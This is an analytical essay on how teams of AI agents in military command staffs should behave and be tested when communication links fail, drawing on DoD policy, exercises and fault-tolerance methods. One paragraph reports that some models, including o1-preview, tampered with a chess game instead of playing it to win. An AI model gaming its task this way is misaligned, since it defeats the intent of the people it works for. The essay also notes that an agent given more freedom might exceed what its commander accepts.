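Suppose a drone that the fires agent controls directly shows the tanks turning towards the southern bridge, where the refugees are. Read literally, the commander's intent to keep the tanks out of the town supports a strike at the bridge. A human officer would probably understand that the commander did not want this, even though the order never mentioned refugees. Can an agent be relied on to do the same?

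The War on the Rocks article suggests judging agents by their results on individual tasks. It cites results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success at a hard task is therefore a poor guide to success at an easier one. Six successes are also weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds only 61% of the time would still pass six tests in a row about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A tester would need 59 successes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent gets a type of decision right at least 95% of the time.

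These tests measure whether a model completes a task, not whether it understands what its instructions leave out. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that understanding in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, where they told models to win at chess against a strong program. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, often tampered with the game instead of playing it. The instruction did not forbid this, just as the commander's intent did not mention refugees. Those models are now well behind the best available, so the result identifies a type of error to test for but does not show how often current agents make it.

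Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 with Donovan, the Scale AI platform that the CSIS team also used. In one, Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. In the other, students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack and never considered Taiwan, and the model did not raise it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the models' design leaves them unable to reason about the unfamiliar. The exercises can't support such a general claim. The students missed Taiwan too, the written scenario did not mention it, and the version of Donovan in the first exercise ran on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal.

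A direct test would give agents a commander's intent, cut their feeds and present situations in which the plan conflicts with its purpose. Experienced officers would separately judge the same situations, as a standard for the agents' answers. Where the officers disagreed, the agents would have no single answer to match.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, from the Department of Defense, once had an explicit rule for lost links. The rule, in the 2012 version, applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. If communications were degraded or lost, these weapons were not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

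The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) dropped that rule. It mentions "communications degradation" only in its definition of failure, as one of several possible causes. A more general rule now requires weapons to complete attacks within limits of time, place and other conditions that match what their commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't must end the attack or get further input from its operator, which may be impossible when the link is down. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the limit on place was new in this version.

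The directive's definitions keep part of the old rule. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If its designers add a mode in which it chooses its own targets during jamming, it becomes an autonomous weapon and generally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so the department has not adopted stop and hold for every case.

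Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review because an operator supervises them and can stop an attack. If a link breaks, the weapon can keep working without that supervision. The directive has no specific rule for this case, though the general limits still apply.

The 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The Council on Foreign Relations says it was signed on 5 June, which puts the deadline for the update at about 3 September. It is unconfirmed whether the department met that deadline.

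The 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It does not mention planning software, but the exclusion appears to cover it, so an agent that drafts a strike for an officer to approve is probably outside the directive. The agent in the bridge example is harder to classify because it sends the order to fire. The directive counts weapon systems that use autonomy to rank targets or time their fire as semi-autonomous weapons, so an agent connected directly to the guns might count as part of one.

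The presidential memorandum is broader and requires all AI in national security to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A cut-off agent would meet that definition only if somebody at its own site could do both.

Guidance on monitoring already exists, but the Pentagon does not apply it consistently. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. A 2021 memo encourages such monitoring but is not a department instruction,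 according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review.

### Machines that have worked without contact

Supporters of autonomous weapons often base their case on the expectation that links will fail. Another article in War on the Rocks calls these weapons increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. In 2019 it announced the results of a three-week trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. A human mission commander set their objectives. When the testers cut off their communications and satellite navigation, the drones kept to the plan's intent, searching for targets and dividing them among themselves against a simulated air defence. The announcement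 did not include a success rate.

CODE supports the second answer for machines that carry their own sensors. The drones could still look for targets after losing contact with their commander, while the fires agent in the bridge example has lost its only view of the enemy. The same distinction applies to a more recent case, the unmanned ship Sea Hunter. According to a War on the Rocks article, the ship tracks submarines with only sparse remote supervision and recently passed from prototype to fleet control. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) also expect drone swarms to work without central control, but they attribute this to simple rules and each drone's awareness of its own surroundings.

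Designers can also train agents to cope with lost messages. In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error, and randomly discarded some of the messages each agent received from its teammates. This made the agents more robust when messages went missing in use. An agent that often has to act without a teammate's message learns to get more from its own observations.

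However, training with random losses prepares an agent poorly for a long blackout. Suppose a fires agent receives one report a minute and its training discards half of them independently. The chance of losing any given run of 20 reports is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). The agent would get plenty of experience with gaps of two or three minutes but almost none with gaps like the one at the bridge, so its training would also need to include long breaks. A unit that relies on a vendor's closed model may be unable to retrain it, and the War on the Rocks article gives this as one reason for wanting control of the model.

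### Can people take the job back?

Handing over to an officer helps only if the officer knows something the agent doesn't. Both have lost the same feed, but an officer with enough time, skill and people can telephone a patrol near the bridge, ask another headquarters or decide that the risk is unacceptable.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why all three may be lacking. Designers automate the work they understand and leave the operator to deal with whatever they could not foresee. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets little practice but has to take over in unusual conditions, when the work needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

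She also noted that operators in manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer who needed that long to get up to speed on the fires agent's work would be ready between 04:00 and 04:15, and the feed returns at 04:05. For a 20-minute break, handing over may therefore amount to holding fire unless the officer was already following the plan. Handing over makes more sense for a break of several hours.

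Recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

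The Army War College exercise shows a different problem, because the players had no time to lose their skills. They took 30 minutes to notice that Donovan's plan ignored resource limits, and even then one of them defended it because "the machine said it was okay". An officer who takes over from a fires agent will probably start from the agent's last plan. If that plan is wrong, the officer could spend the whole 20 minutes following it.

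Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers ready to take over when networks degrade, but they also want far smaller staffs. Suppose twelve officers can each check one target an hour by hand, and an armed force replaces them with three officers and a set of agents that together check 60 an hour. When the agents stop, the three officers can check only three an hour, which is 5% of the new staff's normal rate and a quarter of the old staff's. Practice can keep the three officers competent, but it can't make up for having nine fewer people. A small staff can take over the few decisions that matter most if someone has chosen those decisions beforehand.

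### When the link comes back

Now suppose the break has also separated the fires agent from headquarters, and each has changed the plan separately. At 03:50 headquarters cancels all strikes on the northern bridge, because refugees have moved there. At 03:55 the fires agent, which has not heard this, brings forward a second strike on the same bridge from 04:30 to 04:10. The link returns at 04:05.

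Many computer systems settle such conflicts by keeping the latest change. Here the agent's change is five minutes newer, so that rule would restore the strike on the refugees. Always keeping headquarters' version would stop the strike, but it could also discard information that only the agent has, such as how many shells the guns have left.

A pair of counters can show that the two plans have diverged. Suppose headquarters has changed the plan six times and the fires agent twice before the break, so both copies carry the numbers (6, 2). During the break the headquarters copy becomes (7, 2) and the agent's becomes (6, 3). Each is ahead on one number, so neither includes the other's latest change. If only headquarters had made a change, the agent could adopt the newer copy. The counters don't show whether the two changes clash, so a program or an officer still has to compare them.

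Sightings and shell counts from both sides of the break can go into one record, since a new report need not cancel an old one. Cancellations should take priority over strikes until someone has checked them, because an officer can reinstate a cancelled strike but can't recall a fired shell. If there are two reasonable plans, the commander who owned the plan before the break should choose between them. This fits the view in War on the Rocks that commanders must own all the risk, and the presidential memorandum's requirement that they stay accountable.

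What the commander can still change depends on what the agent did in the meantime.

| What the agent did while cut off | What people can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Drafted a strike | Delete the draft |
| Reserved shells | Release them, though another battery may have gone without |
| Sent a convoy | Recall it, at a cost in time and fuel |
| Moved the guns | Move them back, though the enemy may have seen them |
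| Fired | Correct the shell count and find out what the shells hit |

The agent can do the work in the first row freely, and it can usually do the work in the second row if it stays within its own allotment. For the lower rows, it needs clearer authority, given before the link failed. Some actions also become irreversible while nobody is supervising the agent. For example, a convoy that is easy to recall at 03:50 may have unloaded its shells in the wrong valley by 04:05.

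To sort this out, the commander needs a record of what the agent did and what it knew at the time. Annett and Giordano accept that such records are necessary but argue that they are not enough, because listing the data behind a decision does not morally justify it. The record can show that the agent's last report placed the refugees at the southern bridge, but the commander still has to answer for letting the agent fire on a report that old.

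In the example, headquarters has five minutes between the return of the link and the second strike. Comparing the plans may take longer, especially if several agents reconnect at once. As soon as contact returns, the agent should therefore suspend every strike it has not yet carried out and wait for the commander to confirm each one.

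## How can a command system be built to lose function gradually?

When a link fails, a staff can use only the fallbacks its designers have already prepared. The designers can make links stronger and more numerous, so that fewer plans lose a link, or make the agents depend less on links, so that each loss does less harm. The two approaches compete for money. They also conflict to some extent, because agents that can share everything tend to become dependent on all of it.

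### More links or less dependence?

The Pentagon's main effort to add links is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a concept that dates from 2019. It is meant to connect selected American assets on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to share data with allies. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, a report to Congress from April 2025, CJADC2 is supposed to replace a process in which analysts in many operations centres read data from several systems on several screens and type them into another. The department requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal year 2025.

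Adding links helps commanders as long as the links work. US Central Command says that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The same experiments joined two large data systems, so planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a plan. Previously, they had combined documents and slides from two groups of planners. In air defence, the goal is for an Army radar, a Navy ship and an Air Force interceptor to respond together within seconds, without anyone relaying reports by voice, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025). More links can also prevent mistakes, since a wider picture of the airspace might have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado.

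The tenfold figure is Central Command's own, and it counts all targets, whether or not they were correct. It also comes from conditions in which the tools had the data they needed.

The first problem with connecting systems is complexity. GAO writes that full control of a contested battle, using all available data, means linking hundreds of critical systems. A senior Air Force official told GAO that the original slogan, connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", is now largely seen as unrealistic. Among n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 300 systems have 44,850. If each system instead connects to one shared store of data, only 300 connections are needed, but every system then depends on the store. The Army is building something similar in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces separate systems for fires, logistics and airspace with unified data, according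 to *Army leaders*, an announcement from DVIDS, the military's own media service.

Each connection also gives an intruder another way in. John Breitenbach of RTI, which sells software for connecting military systems, says in *Connected combat* that spreading data across more networks expands "the attack surface". Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that an early version of NGC2 had security flaws, which the Army says it has since mitigated.

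Radio links also put their users at risk, because an enemy can locate a transmitter without being able to read its messages. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* lists command posts among the most vulnerable sites, since they often stay in one place and transmit steadily. Bartlett's *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable* describes an enemy that detects a headquarters at 02:21, locates it by 02:24 and has drones and artillery fire on the way by 02:28. Bartlett names no unit, so the timeline may be only an illustration. Armada International cites anecdotal evidence from Ukraine that Russian forces can aim artillery at a transmitter within minutes of locating its signal.

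Bartlett concludes that a formation is fragile if it needs continuous communication. Agents that need less data also transmit less. An intelligence agent that sends a five-second update every minute transmits for 300 seconds an hour. If it sent a ten-second message only when its forecast changed, and that happened twice an hour, it would transmit for 20 seconds.

Agents that act independently coordinate less well. Andreas Hellander runs Scaleout, a company that sells software for training and running AI away from central servers. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, he warns that targeting from a partial or stale picture is risky, and that local logistics decisions may be bad for the wider force. The two air-defence cells that divided their interceptors in advance had a similar problem when most of the missiles went to one of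 them.

Hiding a headquarters can require more links between its agents. Lynch (2026), in *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts*, argues that mobile, highly networked command posts are still easy to find and destroy. He wants the Army to put headquarters underground or split them among civilian buildings. A split headquarters loses less when a missile hits one building, but its agents then have to exchange data between buildings instead of over a short cable in one room. Lynch would send this data over commercial networks, where it is harder to distinguish from other traffic.

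Supporters of the two approaches agree on more than their slogans suggest. CJADC2's requirements document includes decentralised execution, in which orders let subordinates choose their methods. Breitenbach, whose company sells connectivity, says that systems at the front must keep working when they are cut off. The two sides still disagree about how often the links will be up, and how much performance a staff should give up when they are up to do better when they fail.

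### When gradual loss is worth its price

Suppose system A scores 100 when fully connected and 20 when degraded, while system B scores 90 and 80. The scores are invented. B gives up 10 points when all the links work and gains 60 when they don't. If c is the share of time that the system is fully connected, the average scores are

A = 100c + 20(1 − c) = 20 + 80c

B = 90c + 80(1 − c) = 80 + 10c

The two are equal when 20 + 80c = 80 + 10c. That gives 70c = 60, so c = 6/7, or about 86%. B is better when the system is fully connected for less than that share of the time.

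| Time fully connected | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0 | 89.5 |
| 86% | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| 77% | 81.6 | 87.7 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 85.0 |

If each link works 95% of the time, the chain of five links described earlier is complete only 77% of the time. At 77%, B is ahead of A by about six points, so a planner who considers only the reliability of each link might choose A by mistake.

The average also gives every hour equal weight, although links are most likely to fail during an attack. Suppose an hour with broken links matters w times as much as an hour with working links. If the links work 95% of the time, A's advantage is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and B's is 0.05 × 60 × w = 3w, so B is better if w is more than about 3.2.

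The choice of system may change how often the links are up. An enemy can take 80 points from A by jamming but only 10 from B, so it has more reason to jam A. A staff that chose A because its links had been reliable might find them less reliable afterwards.

### Design measures and the faults they leave

Designers can make losses more gradual in several ways, but each protects against some faults and leaves others.

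| Measure | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Physically independent second path | One path fails | Both paths carry the same bad message |
| Age limit on data | The receiver uses stale data | Recent data are wrong |
| Required evidence fields | Part of a message is missing | Every field is present but one is false |
| Delayed resending with duplicate suppression | A message is lost briefly | The link stays down |
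| Circuit breaker | Agents keep calling one that has failed | The caller still lacks the answer |
| Local copies of models and data | A distant data centre is out of reach | The copies grow old and diverge |
| Ranked backup channels | The main channel fails | The backup carries much less |

**Backup links.** Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directs the Army's work on future command and control, told The Washington Times (2025) that sharing data by other means, such as networks of radios that relay for one another, is complicated when the satellite connection is down. Ashish Parikh, co-chief executive of the radio maker Doodle Labs, argues in Military Embedded Systems' *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (2026) that single-band radios fail abruptly under jamming, while radios that change bands automatically can lose capacity gradually. He adds that extra bands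 help little if an operator has to switch them by hand. His company sells such radios, but his argument fits the earlier arithmetic on shared failures. The bands in one radio still share a battery and a vehicle, and one shell can disable them all.

**Age limits.** The rates in the bridge example set a maximum age for reports on each target. If the tanks change route on average once every two hours, a commander who wants at least 95% confidence that a report still holds can use it for 120 × ln(1/0.95) = 6.2 minutes. For the fuel depot, which moves about once a month, the same rule allows about 37 hours. Agents have to measure a report's age from when the sensor saw the target. If each agent instead stamps the report with the time it was forwarded, an hour-old sighting can look a minute old.

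A conventional program can reject any target report that lacks a position, a time of observation, a source or a statement about civilians. To prevent the language model that writes the report from filling blank fields with guesses, the program should copy facts such as the time directly from the sensor's record. Too many compulsory fields would cause unnecessary rejections. If each field is missing independently 2% of the time, a report with ten compulsory fields is rejected 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and one with four is rejected 8% of the time.

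**Resending.** Agents can avoid overloading a weak link by waiting longer after each failed attempt. An agent that tries every ten seconds during a 20-minute break makes 120 attempts. If it starts with a ten-second wait and doubles it each time, it makes only six, but the next wait is so long that the agent could take more than ten minutes to notice that the link is back. With a maximum wait of one minute, it makes 21 attempts and finds the restored link within a minute. Each agent should also vary its waits at random, so that they don't all resend at the same time. On a radio link, fewer attempts also mean fewer signals for an enemy to locate. If an order arrives twice, duplicate suppression stops the second copy from sending another convoy.

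A **circuit breaker**, named after the electrical device, stops a program from calling a service that has failed several times in a row. The program uses a fallback for a set time, then makes one trial call and resumes normal calls if that works. Suppose a fires agent has ten questions for a logistics agent and waits two minutes for each answer. If the logistics agent is down, the fires agent spends 20 minutes waiting. A breaker that stops calls after three failures reduces the wait to six minutes. The breaker also has to count replies that fail the check on evidence fields, because an agent may respond with only half a report.

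Hellander says that in Scaleout's design, a disconnected machine keeps using its local copy of the last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. This protects a headquarters against the loss of a distant data centre if it has enough power and cooling for its own computers. A local model may miss an update that another headquarters has received, so each message should include the version of the model that produced it.

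**Backup channels.** Military units rank their communication channels in a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). A headquarters might use a satellite data link first, then a ground data radio, then voice radio and finally a courier. Lower-ranked channels usually carry less information. Reading a 2,000-word estimate aloud takes about 15 minutes at 130 words a minute, while a 40-word version takes less than 20 seconds. A PACE plan for agents therefore needs a version of each message that fits each channel. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Army was doing something similar for human staffs by deciding the "minimum essential products" for each level of command, from corps to platoon.

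Both ends also have to change channel together. If the fires agent moves to voice radio while the intelligence agent keeps trying the data radio, no message will pass between them even if both channels work. They can't reliably negotiate the change over a link that has just failed, but they can follow a rule set beforehand, such as "listen on the next channel every quarter of an hour", just as agreed start times spare planners some of their messages.

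In the fault-injection experiments, resending repaired lost messages and evidence checks repaired incomplete ones, so no single measure would have been enough. The measures can also interfere with each other. If messages expire after six minutes, one that needs several attempts over seven minutes arrives too late, and resending it past the limit only uses up channel capacity.

### One staff in four states

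For example, a staff might have an intelligence agent, a fires agent and a logistics agent, each following rules for four states. The age limits are the ones above, six minutes for tanks and 37 hours for the depot. The short report is the 40-word version, which includes the position, time, source and any civilians nearby.

| State | Intelligence agent | Fires agent | Logistics agent | Who approves a strike |
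|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links up | Sends full estimates as they change | Plans any strike from current estimates and shell counts | Moves shells between batteries on request | The commander |
| Messages more than two minutes late | Sends the short report first and the full estimate later | Plans against tanks only if the report will be within its age limit at the time of firing | Uses current counts but moves shells only within shares agreed earlier | The commander, who sees the age of each report |
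| Link between intelligence and fires lost | Sends short reports through the logistics agent | Plans from these reports, with the same age limits | Passes the reports on unchanged, with their original times | The commander, once a program has checked the required fields |
| Isolated from each other and from headquarters | Keeps collecting reports and stores them | Drafts plans, and carries out only strikes on fixed targets that the commander approved before the break | Supplies the nearest battery from its own stock and logs each delivery | The commander in advance, then an officer at the guns just before firing |

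Suppose the link between the intelligence and fires agents fails at 03:45, before a strike on the northern bridge planned for 04:00. At 03:48 the fires agent concludes the link is lost and asks for reports through the logistics agent. A drone sees the tanks at 03:56, still heading for the northern bridge, and a short report reaches the fires agent at 03:58. The sighting will be four minutes old at 04:00, so the commander can approve the strike. If the drone sees refugees on the bridge instead, the warning reaches the fires agent by the same route.

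Suppose a jammer blocks every link at 03:45. At 04:00 the last sighting of the tanks will be at least 15 minutes old, so the strike on them has to wait. If the commander has already approved a strike on the fuel depot, and a drone saw the depot at 22:00 the evening before, that strike can still go ahead with the consent of the officer at the guns. The staff can no longer hit moving targets, but it can still hit fixed targets that the commander approved before the links failed.

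The agents need a way to tell which state they are in. Each could send a short signal every minute, and the others could treat three missing signals in a row as a lost link. If the link randomly drops 5% of the signals, this rule raises a false alarm about once every six days. If it drops half, false alarms occur about every 14 minutes, and the staff keeps changing state. Requiring ten minutes of unbroken signals before an agent returns to a higher state would prevent most of these changes. A regular radio signal also helps an enemy find the sender, so the signals should go by cable where possible.

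A link can also fail in only one direction. The intelligence agent might stop receiving the fires agent's messages while its own still get through. If each signal includes the time its sender last received one from the other agent, the fires agent can detect that its messages aren't arriving, and both agents can use the rules for a lost link.

The agents may come from different companies, but they all need the same table. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that autonomous systems need standards for behaviour as well as for communication, for example to keep one system from firing where another is moving. *Beyond the algorithm*, Military Aerospace's commentary on the Pentagon's Agent Network announcement, says engineers still have questions to answer, including what happens when connectivity is intermittent.

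### How to test it

Netflix engineers popularised a testing method called chaos engineering, which began with a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) sets out the method. The testers choose a measure of normal service and predict that it will stay steady. They then cause a realistic fault and check whether the measure changes. Netflix did this on its live service, because a copy might lack some hidden dependency. A headquarters at war can't risk causing faults in its live system, but a full exercise with real equipment comes close to a live test.

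A test of a command staff could start by cutting each link in turn, then every pair. With ten links, that makes 10 single cuts and 45 pairs. The testers should then find each group of links that could fail from the same cause and cut the whole group at once, even if it has six links. To find these groups, they can list what each link uses, including its radio band, power supply, data centre and software version, and look for anything that appears more than once.

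After testing each cut with dropped messages, testers should repeat it with late, shortened, altered and old ones, because language-model agents usually notice when a message is missing but often don't notice when one has been shortened. The tool that Seyedghorban and colleagues built can target a fault at a particular sender, receiver or stage of the work. It marks the fault in the run's record, so testers can compare the run step by step with a fault-free run. The tool does not yet alter messages between agents or replace them with old ones, so testers would need to add those functions.

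Testing 55 cuts with five kinds of fault and 20 repetitions each takes 5,500 runs. The repetitions matter because language-model agents vary from run to run. At a success rate of around half, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 runs and about 10 with 100. Testers with a limited budget could run every cut a few times and repeat the most damaging ones more often.

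A graph of the results should show both average and worst-case performance for each number of links lost. If cutting any one of nine links leaves a score of 95, but cutting the tenth leaves 20, the average is 87.5, which hides the one link whose loss can stop the staff. The score should count correct plans backed by sound evidence, and silent failures should be counted separately.

Recovery needs a separate test, in which testers restore the links while the agents still have a full load of work. They then record how long the backlog takes to clear, how many orders the agents repeat and how many plans conflict. Simulated units can supply the load. DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes a team of more than 100 people who supplied such a load for an NGC2 exercise in July 2026 by simulating enemy forces and additional American divisions.

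Department of Defense guidance covers part of this work. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes failure path testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a system as it operates and can step in. But the guidebook excludes decision aids for people "that do not physically act", which would leave out most staff agents. Planning agents fit better under the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) or *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), its manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

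After an exercise in January and February 2026, Army testers reported that the part of NGC2 that carries data between users was resilient and effective, though "not stressed to the fullest capacity", according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). They left it to later events to determine how the shared data and the cloud work together over denied or degraded links. On 29 July, after a larger exercise against an opposing force in the California desert, the Army announced that it was ready to extend NGC2 across the service. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called the system "functional but not optimized".

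Army officials put the cost of the full system for that one division at more than $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, and the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. A design fault will be cheaper to fix before most of those units have the system.

Commanders have reasons not to cut their own links in training. Lynch writes that in exercises commanders are judged mostly on how well their staff plans, and a simulated strike on the headquarters uses up scarce training time. Bartlett suggests limiting how long a headquarters can transmit during an exercise. Past that limit, the trainers would treat it as detected and eventually as destroyed. The results of these exercises would also have to reach other units. GAO found that the lessons of data-sharing experiments had not spread widely, and it lists its recommendation to fix this as still open.

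### When the damage exceeds every planned fallback

The table of four states ends with isolation. It does not cover a case in which the isolation lasts three days, the officer at the guns is wounded and the battery has to move to a valley for which it has no map. A fifth row could cover this case, but others would still fall outside the table. David Woods, who studies how people and machines handle surprises, calls a system's ability to stretch beyond such limits graceful extensibility. It differs from graceful degradation, which follows a plan for losing function, because it is what the system can still do when the plan no longer applies. Woods's paper *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018) treats it as the opposite of brittleness.

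In Woods's account, every unit has a limited capacity to adapt. As demands grow, the unit uses up that capacity and approaches saturation, the point at which it can't respond to anything new. No unit can always avoid saturation alone, so each needs neighbours that notice when it is in trouble and lend it capacity before its own runs out.

For the fires agent, this means asking for help early enough for it to arrive in time. Suppose an isolated gun battery has 60 shells and fires ten an hour, and a courier needs three hours to bring more. The agent has to alert the officers beside it when 30 shells remain, because waiting until the shells run out would leave the battery with none for three hours. The agent could track the hours until its data expire or its power runs out in the same way.

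A broken link cuts a unit off from its neighbours, so this part of Woods's theory gives some support to those who want more links. A staff can do its routine work with few messages and still keep a courier, a spare radio and an officer who knows the next unit well. The officer should also have the authority to change the rules, since the agents' written limits were not meant for this situation. A capable language model might help by suggesting unplanned uses for equipment, but the same freedom could lead it to go beyond what its commander would accept.

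Woods gives general principles rather than a score, so a designer can't calculate how much spare capacity is enough. Testers could still look for spare capacity during an exercise. After the planned cuts, the exercise director could add a problem that no fallback mode covers, without warning the staff or the software's builders. The testers would record how long the staff took to recognise that its rules no longer fitted the situation, whom it managed to reach, and what work it could still do an hour later.
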